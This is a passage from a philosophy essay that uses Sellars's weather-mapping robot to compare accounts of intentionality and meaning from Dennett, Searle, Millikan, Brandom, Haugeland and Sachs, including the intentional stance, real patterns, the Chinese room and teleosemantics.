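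Our way of knowing about the match is still circular, because we can investigate whether our sentences match the world only by using more sentences. Koons and Sachs accept that we have no access to reality that bypasses our concepts. But this does not make the match itself depend on our concepts. People calibrate thermometers against other thermometers, yet the temperature of a room doesn't depend on what they conclude. Rorty was right that picturing can't justify a belief to someone who doubts it, but if he inferred that picturing explains nothing, he was wrong. The way Isabella's failures vary with the errors in her map still needs explaining, and she has those failures whether or not she has heard of picturing.

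The appeal to feedback assumes goals but not meaning. The wet match counts as a failure only because Isabella wanted a flame. Goals need not depend on meaning, though, since hunger can give an animal a goal without giving it thoughts.

Another difficulty is what does the picturing. Sellars thought that the same sentence both pictures and signifies, and on the robot's tape a single mark can do both. Sachs instead assigns human picturing to non-linguistic maps in the brain. He develops the idea with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. He acknowledges that this separates picturing from signifying more than Sellars intended. It also changes the picturing requirement, because a person who says "lightning" must then have a brain that keeps track of storms, but the word itself need not be part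 of the picture.

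## Are the engineer's description and the intentional one both true of the same machine?

In 1960 Sellars contrasted an electronic engineer's account of the robot with talk about it "in human terms", but did not name the contrast. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

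From the physical stance, the player works out the move from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. From the design stance, she relies on what each part or line of the program is for and assumes that it does its job. From the intentional stance, she asks which move would be most rational given the computer's goals and information, and expects the computer to make it. This prediction will fail if a part breaks or the design is poor. Dennett thought she had little choice but to use the intentional stance, because even the designers of the best chess computers of 1971 could no longer predict the machines' moves from the design stance.

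Sellars's engineer takes two of Dennett's three stances, mostly the design stance. Dennett's example of the design stance is a radio engineer who uses a wiring diagram to predict what a circuit will do, assuming that every resistor and transistor works as designed. When the robot breaks down, its engineer switches to the physical stance and looks for a wet connector or a burnt wire.

The difference matters because the design stance depends on functions, and a function involves a purpose. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (2020) separates an "intentional designer stance" from a "teleological design stance", and denies that the design stance lies between the physical and intentional stances. An engineer who says that the scanner is for reading the tape may be reporting what its designers wanted. If so, she is already talking about beliefs and desires, though the designers' rather than the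 robot's.

Engineers also talk about signals, messages and commands. Dennett says a theorist who uses such words takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a message is no use without something that understands it. The theorist repays the loan by replacing whatever understands the message with parts that don't need to understand anything. Sellars takes out such a loan when he writes about the robot's "sentences" and "inferences", and his quotation marks show where. He repays it by describing the wiring, since the scanner only has to close a switch when a certain shape passes under it.

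### The robot goes into the barn

Suppose the engineers add a resolution to the robot on the road: "Whenever lightning strikes within five kilometres of me, I shall go to the barn." The barn is 200 metres away along a track. Lightning strikes the hill, three kilometres away, and the robot drives to the barn.

The engineer reports that a returning signal made the printer stamp "::" and some numerals. A circuit compared the numerals with the robot's own position and got a distance below five, which triggered the resolution. The motors then ran until the robot's position matched the barn's. In intentional terms, the robot believed that lightning was near, wanted to be safe, and took shelter. The table shows what each description leads us to expect when circumstances change.

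| Circumstances | Engineer's description | Intentional description |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts 50 metres farther from the barn | The motors run longer, because the wiring compares positions and does not count turns of the wheels. | It goes to the barn. |
| The wind has taken the roof off the barn | The robot drives to the barn and stays there. | It looks for shelter somewhere else. |
| The battery is nearly flat | The robot stops after 120 metres. | It goes to the barn. |
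| Rain in a connector sends a false pulse on a clear day | The printer stamps "::" and the robot drives to the barn. | It falsely believes that lightning is near and takes shelter. |
| A short circuit connects the resolution to the wrong motor | The robot drives up the hill into the storm. | It goes to the barn. |

The intentional description still predicts the robot's behavior well when the robot starts farther away, and it requires no information about the wiring. Dennett makes the same point about a mouse trained to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If someone moves the bar an inch farther away, a psychologist whose law mentions only the four steps must predict that the mouse will stop short and jab at the air. Everyone else expects a fifth step, because they think of the mouse as trying to reach the bar.

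The missing roof shows that the description attributed too much to the robot, which has no general wish to be safe, only a resolution about a barn. Its trip to the barn could not have shown this, because behaviour is evidence of a belief only if we assume a desire, and vice versa. In Dennett's example, a man's standing under a tree suggests that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry. We can correct our account of the robot by saying that it merely wants to be in the barn during storms. Dennett thinks that if we have to make many such corrections, we end up with a design-stance description.

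The descriptions differ most when a sensor fails. In purely physical terms nothing has gone wrong, since water conducts electricity and the pulse travels down the cable as any pulse would. From the design stance, the sensor has malfunctioned, because its job is to detect flashes. From the intentional stance, the entry on the tape is false, but the trip to the barn was reasonable given what the robot believed. Only someone who knew about the water could have predicted the false entry. Once it is on the tape, an observer who knows that the robot is misinformed can predict the trip without knowing what caused the error.

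A fault in the robot's reasoning is harder to describe in intentional terms. If the robot prints "lightning near" and drives uphill, we could say that it wants to be struck, but nothing else it does supports this. Dennett concludes that intentional explanation cannot account for breakdowns, so we have to go back to describing the wiring.

The two descriptions do not contradict each other when a sensor fails, since the engineer's gives the cause of the entry and the intentional one classifies the entry as false. They can lead to conflicting predictions, as with the flat battery, and then the engineer's prediction is right. One might conclude that the engineer's description is the true one and the other is a rough version of it.

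### Logically irreducible, causally reducible

Sellars had rejected that conclusion in "A Semantical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem" (1953). He held that talk of thoughts is logically irreducible to talk of causes but causally reducible to it. In *How to Naturalize Sensory Consciousness and Intentionality within a Process Monism*, Seibt (2016) credits O'Shea with reminding readers that Sellars was committed to both claims, since some had nearly dismissed the claim of causal reducibility.

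Logical irreducibility means that no sentence about causes has the same meaning as a sentence about thoughts. "The robot believes that lightning struck the hill" does not mean "The tape has a :: next to the numerals for the hill," because another robot could have the same belief and use a different mark, or use "::" for hail. Describing the mark by its usual causes and effects instead of its shape does not fix the translation. The belief is false if there was no lightning, and we cannot tell from a list of usual causes which of them the robot is wrong to respond to. According to Seibt, Sellars thought that the translation would still fail if we included the causal features of everything involved in the mark's use.

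Causal reducibility means that we can explain everything that happens when the robot has a belief without using the word "belief". The engineer can fully explain why the printer stamped the mark, why the scanner responded and why the wheels turned without mentioning thoughts. Similarly, in the Texan chess game, a mechanic could explain how every car got to its county, even though no sentence about engines and roads means the same as "White has castled".

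The two kinds of talk can still convey the same information. A visitor may learn from a sign saying "You must not swim here" that the current is strong, although the sentence does not mean that. Similarly, an engineer who hears that "::" means lightning can work out that the mark tends to appear after flashes and to lead to entries about thunder, because she already knows how people use the word "lightning". She could also have learned this from a list of causes and effects.

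Sellars used this idea against Karl Popper's argument for dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. Popper had pointed out that the relation between a name and what it names cannot be defined in causal terms, and he took this to support dualism. In *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism* (1954), Sellars accepted the point about names but thought that dualism would follow only if "E is the name of x" described something, as "E is heavier than x" does. He held that people use sentences of the first kind to convey how an expression is used, and that this is "no more describing-talk than is obligation-talk". "You ought to keep your promise" is not a sentence of physics either, but that is no reason to think that a promise has a non-physical part.

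If the intentional description doesn't describe anything, as this reply says, it is hard to see how it could be true. Sellars's later view of meaning as classification helps. In a game of chess played with cars, someone who calls a car a pawn says something about it, and she is wrong if the players use it as a rook. Similarly, "'::' means lightning" is false if the mark has the role of our word "hail". So Sellars went too far in denying that such talk describes. He only needed to say that it doesn't report a further relation, beyond the mark's role, that physics would have to account for.

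Seibt reads Sellars's thesis of logical irreducibility as tied to a stage of science in which scientists think of causes as mechanical, and suggests that the irreducibility is only temporary. On her interpretation, his philosophy points toward a science of self-organising processes, which could describe how regulation gradually increases, with norms at the highest level. Such a science might well explain how systems come to correct themselves. But it would also have to distinguish corrections that are improvements from those that aren't, since a missile with a crossed wire also adjusts its course, without improving it.

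### Does a belief do anything?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a belief can be a cause of movement even if the wiring explains every movement. His example is a restaurant with a sign in its window reading "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take it to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the letters does. Dennett thinks that anyone who finds a pattern of this kind has found a causal power, because changing what people take the sign to mean reliably changes the size of the crowd.

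An engineer could do a similar experiment on the robot. If she replaces "::" with "%%" everywhere, on the tape and in the scanner, the robot still goes to the barn when lightning strikes. If she changes a single "::" to the mark for hail, it stays on the road. The first change alters many more shapes, but only the second alters an entry's role. So we can use roles to predict which changes will affect the robot's behaviour, even though on each occasion a particular shape closes a particular switch. This fits causal reducibility, because the role is not an extra cause that turns the wheels alongside the motor.

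### What makes the intentional description true?

Some philosophers think the intentional description is only convenient. Several of Dennett's remarks from 1971 suggest this, such as that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". Lancaster University's course notes, *The Intentional Stance*, give the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary that a thing is an intentional system whenever treating it as rational helps us predict what it will do. On this reading, anyone who asks whether the robot really has beliefs misunderstands what the stance is for.

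But we still need to explain why it is convenient to talk about beliefs and desires. Dennett points out that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart is accurate about the coast. Astrologers also have an elaborate system for describing people, but nobody has got rich by betting on its predictions. Talk of beliefs and desires does help people win bets, so Dennett concludes that it captures something real, which he calls a pattern.

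Dennett defines a pattern using a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. In each row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, except that a few dots are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer, because identifying one of the 900 dots takes ten bits, so nine wrong dots add only 90. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett says that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

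He then applies the idea to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it can predict everything without error. Some groups of cells crawl across the grid, and mathematicians have shown that one could build a general-purpose computer from such groups. It would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across.

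Such a computer could play chess. An observer could work out its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over many thousands of ticks, or she could look for White's best move and probably get the answer in a minute. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and wreck the machine. But both descriptions would be true of the same cells. Nothing in this world is hidden, so the chess player cannot be an additional thing behind the cells, but an observer who knew only the rule would miss the chess player, even though it is there.

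Dennett accepts the surprising consequence that two patterns can be equally real and still conflict. He imagines that Brown and Jones both predict what a woman called Ella will do. Each is usually right, but they make different mistakes. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right about this, Jones may have the better record elsewhere, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. He says the same of two people who agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. The robot's entries for the lighthouse beam are such a case, unless we appeal to what its engineers intended.

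Other philosophers require more than a pattern in behaviour. Jerry Fodor held that people have beliefs only if their brains contain sentence-like structures, written in a "language of thought". Sellars's robot would easily pass this test, since it has sentences on a tape. Dennett replies that orderly behaviour need not come from an equally orderly process inside. Natural selection favoured birds' wings that conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but the wings contain no statement of those principles. Dennett credits Sellars as one of the few to notice this kind of regularity, which lies between a planet moving according to physical law and a person looking up a rule.

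Millhouse (2021) offers a stricter test than Dennett's without requiring sentences in the head. If a physical system has a pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of the system as having that pattern. A short program could turn the robot's tape into a weather record, since it would need only a small dictionary of marks and a rule for reading numerals. A program that turned the tape into a game of chess would need a separate instruction for nearly every entry. The test therefore counts against interpretations that work only because someone has listed the pairings one by one.

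Sellars's view falls somewhere between Dennett's and Fodor's. He explained meaning by role, and a role includes steps from one inner state to another, so the truth of "it believes that lightning is near" depends partly on what happens inside the robot. But the inner states don't have to resemble sentences. Dennett treats prediction as the central purpose of intentional talk, while for Sellars it also lets us say that the robot was wrong.

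### Thermostats and lookup tables

If successful prediction is enough for belief, a thermostat seems to qualify. We can predict that it will switch on the heating by assuming that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett does not entirely reject this conclusion. In *Dennett's Ark*, a review of Dennett's work in the London Review of Books, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird notes that Dennett sometimes extends the intentional stance to thermostats.

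Dennett's defence is that we ascribe beliefs with more or less reserve. He observes that we put "believes" in quotation marks when we say that a newly hatched duckling, which follows the first moving thing it sees, "believes" that thing is its mother. The less adaptable the behaviour, the more we hedge. His account of patterns gives a reason for this. "The metal strip bends and closes a switch" is as short as a description of what the thermostat believes and wants, so talking about its beliefs doesn't simplify anything. In "True Believers" (1981) he added that the thermostat's belief has hardly any definite content, because the same device would regulate something else if connected to other sensors and motors. Repurposing the robot's symbols this way is much harder, because its entries about places, times and distances have to fit together.

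Ned Block's 1981 objection is more serious because it concerns a machine that behaves as well as a person. Block imagined that programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and gives the next line from the list. It would converse intelligently, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. One could use the same method to build a version of the robot that is outwardly indistinguishable from the original. Instead of a tape, it would have a table with one row for every possible history of sensor readings, and each row would list which motors to run.

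Dennett's main reply was that no such table could exist, because the number of rows grows too fast. Even if the sensors reported only "flash" or "no flash" once a second, five minutes of readings would require 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that copes with storms must therefore use some shorter method. This is a good reason to expect inner structure in anything that behaves intelligently, but it does not answer Block's question of whether the table would understand anything if it did exist. Dennett cannot easily say that it would not, since he had argued in 1971 that the success of intentional predictions does not confirm any particular inner design.

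Sellars can reply that the robot has a single entry for "thunder follows lightning", while a lookup table with a separate row for each history has nothing that does the same job. Suppose the engineer changes the delay in the robot's entry from nine seconds to twelve. The robot then expects all thunder from the hill three seconds later, because every such prediction uses that entry. To get the same result from the table, she would have to rewrite an enormous number of rows, because each row affects only one history. The table also has no mark that turns up whenever the machine has to deal with lightning. An interpreter could group together all the rows in which there has just been a flash and call the group a belief, but the group would exist only in the interpreter's description, because nothing in the machine responds to it.

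This answer implies that an intentional description can predict perfectly and still be false. An example from Dennett makes that seem hard to accept. As Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* summarises it, Mary is a person, Ruth copies Mary's design, and Sally has a different design but behaves in the same way. It would be odd to deny that Sally has beliefs merely because her insides are unusual. Sellars does not have to deny it, because different designs can play the same roles, just as cars and pieces of wood can both be pawns. He would have to deny it only if Sally contained nothing but a lookup table, because then whoever wrote the table would have done all her reasoning in advance.

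## What more would the robot need for its symbols to have a meaning of their own?

The robot's engineers also did some of its reasoning in advance. They decided that a flash should produce "::", that three matching pairs are enough for a generalisation, and that the barn is the right place to be in a storm. So one can agree that "::" means lightning and still suspect that it does so only as a word in an encyclopedia does. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, uses the encyclopedia as an example of derived intentionality. Its pages are about thousands of things, but only because people write and consult them for their own purposes. If someone put the text on a computer that answered typed questions, naive users might think they were talking to a person, but the answers would still get their meaning from people. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has by itself,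 as people's thoughts seem to. The worry is that the robot's tape has only derived intentionality, so that "::" means lightning to the engineers but nothing to the robot.

A girl learns her language from her parents, but her words still have meaning after her parents die. If the robot's marks could become independent of its builders in the same way, it wouldn't matter much that the marks originally came from them.

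Philosophers disagree about what more the robot would need, and three variants of it help to show where they differ. In the first, a tornado in a scrapyard happens to assemble an exact copy of the robot, so the copy has no designer. In the second, engineers supply only sensors, motors, a blank tape and a mechanism that tries out connections at random and keeps those that prevent damage to the robot. After a year, this self-taught robot has the same wiring as the original. In the third, twenty robots work along the same road, read one another's tapes and object to entries that conflict with their own.

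### A man inside the robot

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no machine understands anything merely by following a program. One program of the time answered questions about stories, such as one in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although the story doesn't mention this. Searle imagined doing the program's work himself in Chinese, a language he didn't know. He sits in a locked room while people outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters. He identifies the characters only by shape, and a rule book in English tells him which ones to pass back. With good enough rules, his answers could be as good as a native speaker's, yet he would not understand a word. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing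 either.

Unlike the room, Sellars's robot is connected to the world: flashes cause its marks, and its marks turn its wheels. Searle discussed this difference as the "robot reply". He noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined the man from the room inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. Searle concluded that such a robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and its program. On this view, "::" is about lightning only in the minds of the people who built the robot or read its tape.

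He admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would be unable to resist crediting it with thoughts. But once we learned how it worked, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He thought we continue to credit dogs with thoughts because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are. He accepted that a machine could think, since he considered the brain a machine. An artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, possibly even with different chemistry, but he held that a program alone cannot supply those powers.

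However, the man is probably the wrong place to look for understanding. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose objections MacCormick summarises in course notes, observed that some brain cells do fairly intelligent jobs, such as detecting edges in what we see, without having full-blooded intentionality. Nobody concludes that a person understands nothing just because their individual brain cells understand nothing.

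Searle answered this kind of objection to his room argument by supposing that the man memorises the rule book and works outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer works less well for the robot. To take the whole robot into himself, the man would have to replace its camera with his own eyes and its motors with his own legs. He would then see a flash whenever he had to write a certain character, and after a few storms he would probably guess what the character was for. If the camera stays outside him, he is only a part of the robot, and his ignorance doesn't show that the robot lacks understanding, just as a brain cell's ignorance doesn't show that a person lacks it.

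Searle also didn't make clear which causal powers matter. Boden complained that he relied on intuition in supposing that brain tissue is more obviously suited to producing intentionality than metal and silicon. The robot might need to be conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's later accounts of meaning closely connect understanding with consciousness, and critics who reject the connection can hold that a program might produce one without the other. Sellars explained meaning by role, not by consciousness, so an unconscious robot's marks could still mean something in his sense.

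### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett took the opposite approach and argued that our own thoughts have only derived intentionality. He started with an American soft-drink machine that goes into a state he calls Q when someone inserts a quarter. Q "means" that the machine has received a genuine US quarter. Certain worthless metal discs also put the machine into Q, and these cases are mistakes only because its designers and owners want it to detect quarters. The machine follows the same physical laws whether it receives a disc or a quarter.

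Suppose that someone ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines cannot tell the quarter-balboas that Panama minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both coins from the same stock. The machine accepts balboas just as it used to accept quarters, with no change inside it, but in Panama it is right to accept a balboa and wrong to accept a quarter. If the local Pepsi distributor chose the machine for this job, then according to Dennett it correctly identifies the first balboa it accepts. If the machine reached Panama by coincidence, its first acceptance means nothing, though someone may soon notice how useful it is and give its later states a meaning.

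Dennett's opponents can accept all this about vending machines and deny that it applies to people. In reply, he imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate until 2401. She builds a giant robot to carry her capsule, find energy and keep out of danger. While she is unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans, learn from its errors and bargain with other robots, one of which might persuade it to abandon its mission. If the robot's states have only derived meaning because it exists to preserve her, then so do ours, because natural selection built us as what Richard Dawkins called survival machines for our genes. By this standard, Sellars's robot needs nothing more in principle, because its marks, though simpler than our thoughts, also got their meaning from the process that made them.

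On this view, there may be no fact about exactly what a person means. Dennett describes a tribe whose members use the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a similar gas, and they call it glug too. Dennett thinks that if their past and present behaviour doesn't settle whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that family, nothing else does, so there is no answer to whether they have made a mistake. Many people find this hard to believe about themselves, because they seem to know directly what they mean by their own words.

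The word "derived" is also a problem. An encyclopedia gets its meaning from people, whose thoughts already have meaning, but genes don't think about anything. Dennett raises this difficulty himself when he asks how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without representing the reason. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating. This explains how a body part can have a purpose that nobody had in mind. But if thoughts got their meaning from a process that had none, their meaning isn't derived in the way an encyclopedia's is, and some intentionality is original after all. Dennett's argument still supports the case for the robot, because it shows that being built for someone else's ends doesn't disqualify a thing from having thoughts.

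### What the marks were selected to do

Ruth Millikan, a student of Sellars, based a theory of meaning on selection. For her, a thing's proper function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them now. Her definition, she writes, "looks to history rather than merely to present properties or dispositions". A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective.

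To get from functions to meanings, Millikan distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer, which is whatever responds to it. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau illustrates this with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have three alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the first, look up when they hear the second and look down when they hear the third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake, because those are the dangers each response helps against. Even if rustling leaves often set off the first call, it would still mean leopard, because leopards are the danger that climbing a tree helps against.

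On the robot's tape, the printer is the producer, and the scanner and motors are the consumer. If a lighthouse beam sets off the printer, the entry is false, because hiding in a barn from a lighthouse does no good. But the same reasoning can leave a mark's meaning less definite than we might want. If the robot used "::" only to turn down its microphone, the response would help whenever a loud noise was coming, and the mark might mean "bang in nine seconds" rather than "lightning". Going to the barn gives the mark a use unrelated to noise. So the marks have more definite meanings when the robot does more with them.

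If the scanner breaks, nothing responds to the tape, so on Sellars's account of picturing it is no longer a map. On Millikan's theory, however, the tape's entries keep their function, as a diseased heart does, and so they keep their meaning.

A thing can also get a function from whatever produced it, and Millikan calls this a derived proper function. The marks of Sellars's robot get theirs from its engineers' purposes. Their meaning therefore comes from outside the robot, but it is more than a way of speaking, because the function determines which entries are false whether or not anyone reads them.

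The robot from the scrapyard is the standard kind of counterexample to this theory. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to turn a dead tree into an exact copy of him, which walks to his house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson denied that the copy would mean anything by its words, since it had never learned them. Millikan has to say the same of the accidental robot, because it has no history of selection. On her theory, even if both robots print "::" and drive to the barn, only the original's tape is about the storm, although an engineer could not tell the two machines apart without records of their history.

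Her defenders can reply that history often matters in this way. A perfect copy of a banknote is not money if an accident with some ink produced it. But we don't explain why a piece of paper flutters in the wind by saying that it is money. We do explain the original robot's trip to the barn by saying that it believed lightning was near, and that explanation seems just as good for the robot's copy.

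### The parrot and the tie shop

On Robert Brandom's account, the robot would need to reason with its symbols and answer to others for that reasoning. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, he describes a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things. The parrot might do this exactly when a person would, but it doesn't treat red as a colour, or treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green". Its words therefore mean nothing to it, although people can draw conclusions from them, as they do from a thermometer. To apply a concept, a speaker must know in practice what follows from a claim and what would count against it. She must also endorse the claim, so that others can ask her for reasons.

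Sellars's robot does better than the parrot at inference, since it predicts thunder from lightning and treats "thunder" and "peace" as incompatible, but it is less clear that it endorses anything. Brandom discusses an example from Sellars that shows what endorsement adds. John works in a tie shop and has learned his colours in daylight. When the shop installs electric lights, he starts calling blue ties green, and customers correct him outside in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green", which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without endorsing the claim that it is. The robot can't do this, because it has no mark for "looks like lightning". When the lighthouse beam sweeps past, it either stamps "::" or doesn't.

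John has to know when he is reliable so that he can hold back in the right places. O'Shea (2018) points out in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* that Sellars requires observers to have some implicit knowledge of their own reliability, whereas Brandom also allows somebody else to vouch for them. An engineer could vouch for the robot's entries, but then the reasons would be hers. To have its own reasons, the robot needs entries about how well its sensors work near lighthouses, and wiring that takes account of those entries.

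Brandom's account still needs a source for the norms that speakers are held to. John Haugeland offered one when he described a community of conformists, animals that imitate one another and discourage those that deviate. Their behaviour gradually settles into patterns that the members enforce, and this enforcement makes the usual behaviour correct, although nobody has stated a rule. Haugeland also complained that computers "don't give a damn". A solitary robot fails on both counts, because it has no community to object when it stamps "::" for the wrong kind of flash, and it doesn't care about the mistake, though its engineers may.

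Two consequences of this view are hard to accept. If correctness is whatever a community enforces, a whole community can't be wrong, even if all its members mistake the lighthouse for a thunderstorm and rebuke anyone who disagrees. And a lone robot's marks would have no meaning, even if the robot mapped its surroundings, predicted storms and discovered its own errors.

### Rules that the learner need not understand

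Accounts based on rules also face a regress, which Sellars discussed in "Some Reflections on Language Games". If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, the learner must already understand the language used to state them. To learn that language, she would need to obey rules stated in another, and so on. People could invent the card game canasta by writing down its rules because they could already talk, but early humans could not have invented talking that way.

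Sellars's solution rests on his distinction between what ought to be the case, such as a clock's striking on the quarter hour, and what someone ought to do. In the terms that O'Shea takes from Sellars, rules of criticism say what ought to be the case, and people can use them to assess a state or response even if its owner has never heard of them. Rules of action say what someone ought to do, and only someone who understands such a rule can obey it. A learner therefore needs only to conform to rules of criticism, while her trainers, who already have a language, obey the rules of action.

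The robot's engineers are trainers of this kind. Because the robot ought to print "::" after a flash, the engineers ought to solder this wire to that terminal. This puts the robot in the position of a small child. Sellars thought we call a child's first noises words only "by courtesy and anticipation". They really are words once they begin to function properly, although at that point only her parents think about the rules. Later she learns to talk about talking, criticises other people's remarks and her own, and may propose new standards. By then she is a full member of the linguistic community.

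Sachs contrasts a bat that fails to catch a mosquito with a person who calls an alligator a crocodile. The bat has made a mistake of a sort, but it hasn't broken any social practice, because bats have none. The person has used a word incorrectly, and others can correct the mistake. Sellars's robot falls between the two. People have set a standard for its marks, which nobody did for the bat, but the robot can't hold itself or anyone else to that standard. To do so, it would need marks that stand for its own marks, so that it could print something like "the '::' at 14:41 was a mistake" and change its behaviour in response.

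Sellars connected full membership with being a person. At the end of "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962), he wrote that to think of something as a person, be it a human being, a dolphin or a Martian, is to think of it as a member of one's own community, with rights and duties. In his view, this thought expresses an intention about how "we" shall act toward one another, rather than classifying the thing or explaining what it does. An engineer therefore can't discover that the robot is a person by opening its case, although she might discover that it can't take part in the community.

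The meaning of the robot's symbols would then depend on people's willingness to accept the robot as one of them. That may seem to make the meaning derived again, but children depend on acceptance too. Adults treat them as speakers before they fully are, which helps them become speakers.

### Coordination in a shared world

An engineer's report doesn't mention intentions or duties, so it would be useful to know how an engineer would describe a community. Sachs proposes that linguistic behaviour is simply the coordination of feedback systems with one another and with their shared surroundings. Two robots carrying a long beam to the barn will pull against each other if one robot's map puts the barn to the north and the other's puts it to the south. If each can scan the other's tape, find the conflicting entry and correct it, they get the beam inside. In Sachs's view, to say that a mark on one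 tape means the same as a mark on the other is to say that the two are used similarly enough for this kind of cooperation to succeed.

Cooperation only has to work well enough, often enough, for a community to continue from one generation to the next. Sachs then defines a person as a system that coordinates in this way and can say or think "I am one of you". On this proposal, the original robot's tape has meaning to the extent that people can coordinate with the robot. Two robots could also coordinate with each other after all the engineers had left.

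One difficulty is that coordination is common even among bees, which dance to direct other bees to flowers. Sachs can reply that people, unlike bees, also hold one another responsible for what they claim and do. But then responsibility explains the difference between speakers and bees, and coordination is only its background. Cooperation can also succeed when the participants are wrong, since two robots that both mistake the lighthouse for lightning will still carry their beam to the barn without trouble.

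Gauker (2026) observes that Sellars and Davidson, from whom Sachs takes the idea of triangulation, both approached meaning through translation. This raises a further problem, because a translator already has a language. When an engineer translates "::" as "lightning", her own word already has a meaning, but two robots meeting for the first time have no meaningful words to start from. Sachs's best answer is probably that the robots need only adjust what they do until they stop getting in each other's way, without having to state a translation.

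### The same question about four machines

None of these philosophers discussed all four machines, so most of the verdicts in the table come from applying their principles to cases they didn't consider. The question in each case is whether the marks have a meaning of their own.

| | The original robot | The accidental copy | The self-taught robot | Twenty robots that correct one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
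| Searle | No. The meaning is in the minds of its builders and users. | No, and it has no builders to lend it any. | No. Learning only gives it different rules. | No. Each robot merely receives more symbols. |
| Dennett | As much as our thoughts do. | Not until someone finds a use for it. | As much as our thoughts do, though learning doesn't settle exactly what they mean. | The same, with more behaviour for an interpreter to go on. |
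| Millikan | Yes, through functions that come from its engineers. | No. It has no history of selection. | Yes. Its own learning selected the connections. | Yes. Correction favours some uses of a mark over others. |
| Brandom and Haugeland | No. It makes inferences but answers to nobody. | No, for the same reason. | No, for the same reason. | Possibly, if they give one another reasons. |
| Sellars | In part, like the words of a child who doesn't yet know the rules. | It has the right habits, but nobody has set a standard for them. | In part, if its engineers set the standard for its learning. | Yes, if they can criticise and revise their own standards. |
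| Sachs | To the extent that people can coordinate with it. | Yes, once it coordinates with others. | Yes, once it coordinates with others. | Yes, even if there are no people. |

Dennett's verdict on the accidental copy is the least certain. It follows from what he says about a vending machine that reaches Panama by coincidence. But in his later work on patterns, he holds that a description in terms of beliefs is true when it captures a real regularity in behaviour, and such a description would capture the copy's behaviour as well as the original's.

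The self-taught robot tests Millikan's theory because no ancestor or engineer selected its particular connections. Critics argue that she cannot give functions to traits that first appear in an individual's lifetime. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that they have misunderstood her. Millikan's own example is the chameleon. Its skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on, so when it sits on something no chameleon has ever met, the new pattern has the function of matching that thing. In the same way, a mechanism for learning useful connections can give a function to each connection it makes.

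Fred Dretske, whose letters Dennett quotes, went further and made learning essential. He thought that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but couldn't have it when first made, because its states would then have only the functions that engineers had assigned to them. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the time when a state is acquiring its meaning and the time when it can be mistaken, and he doubted that anything marks that line. The objection is serious for Dretske, who wanted each state to have one definite meaning. It matters less to someone who thinks that a mark can resemble our word "lightning" more or less closely, since the resemblance can grow as the robot learns. Dennett's objection is harder to avoid. If a year of trial and error can give a connection a meaning, it is unclear why millions of years of natural selection couldn't do the same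 for an inborn one.

Whether the twenty robots' symbols have a meaning of their own depends a lot on how the robots correct one another. They might only count votes, much as some spacecraft computers store three copies of a number and go with the majority when one differs. The copies don't give one another reasons. Suppose that nineteen robots stamp "::" when the lighthouse beam sweeps past, and the twentieth prints that no thunder followed. Robots that only count votes will erase the dissenting entry, but if they can treat the missing thunder as a reason, they will cancel their own entries and become more careful about flashes from that direction. Such a group can be wrong as a whole, and a single member can show that it is, even if no engineer is left to tell them what "::" was supposed to mean.

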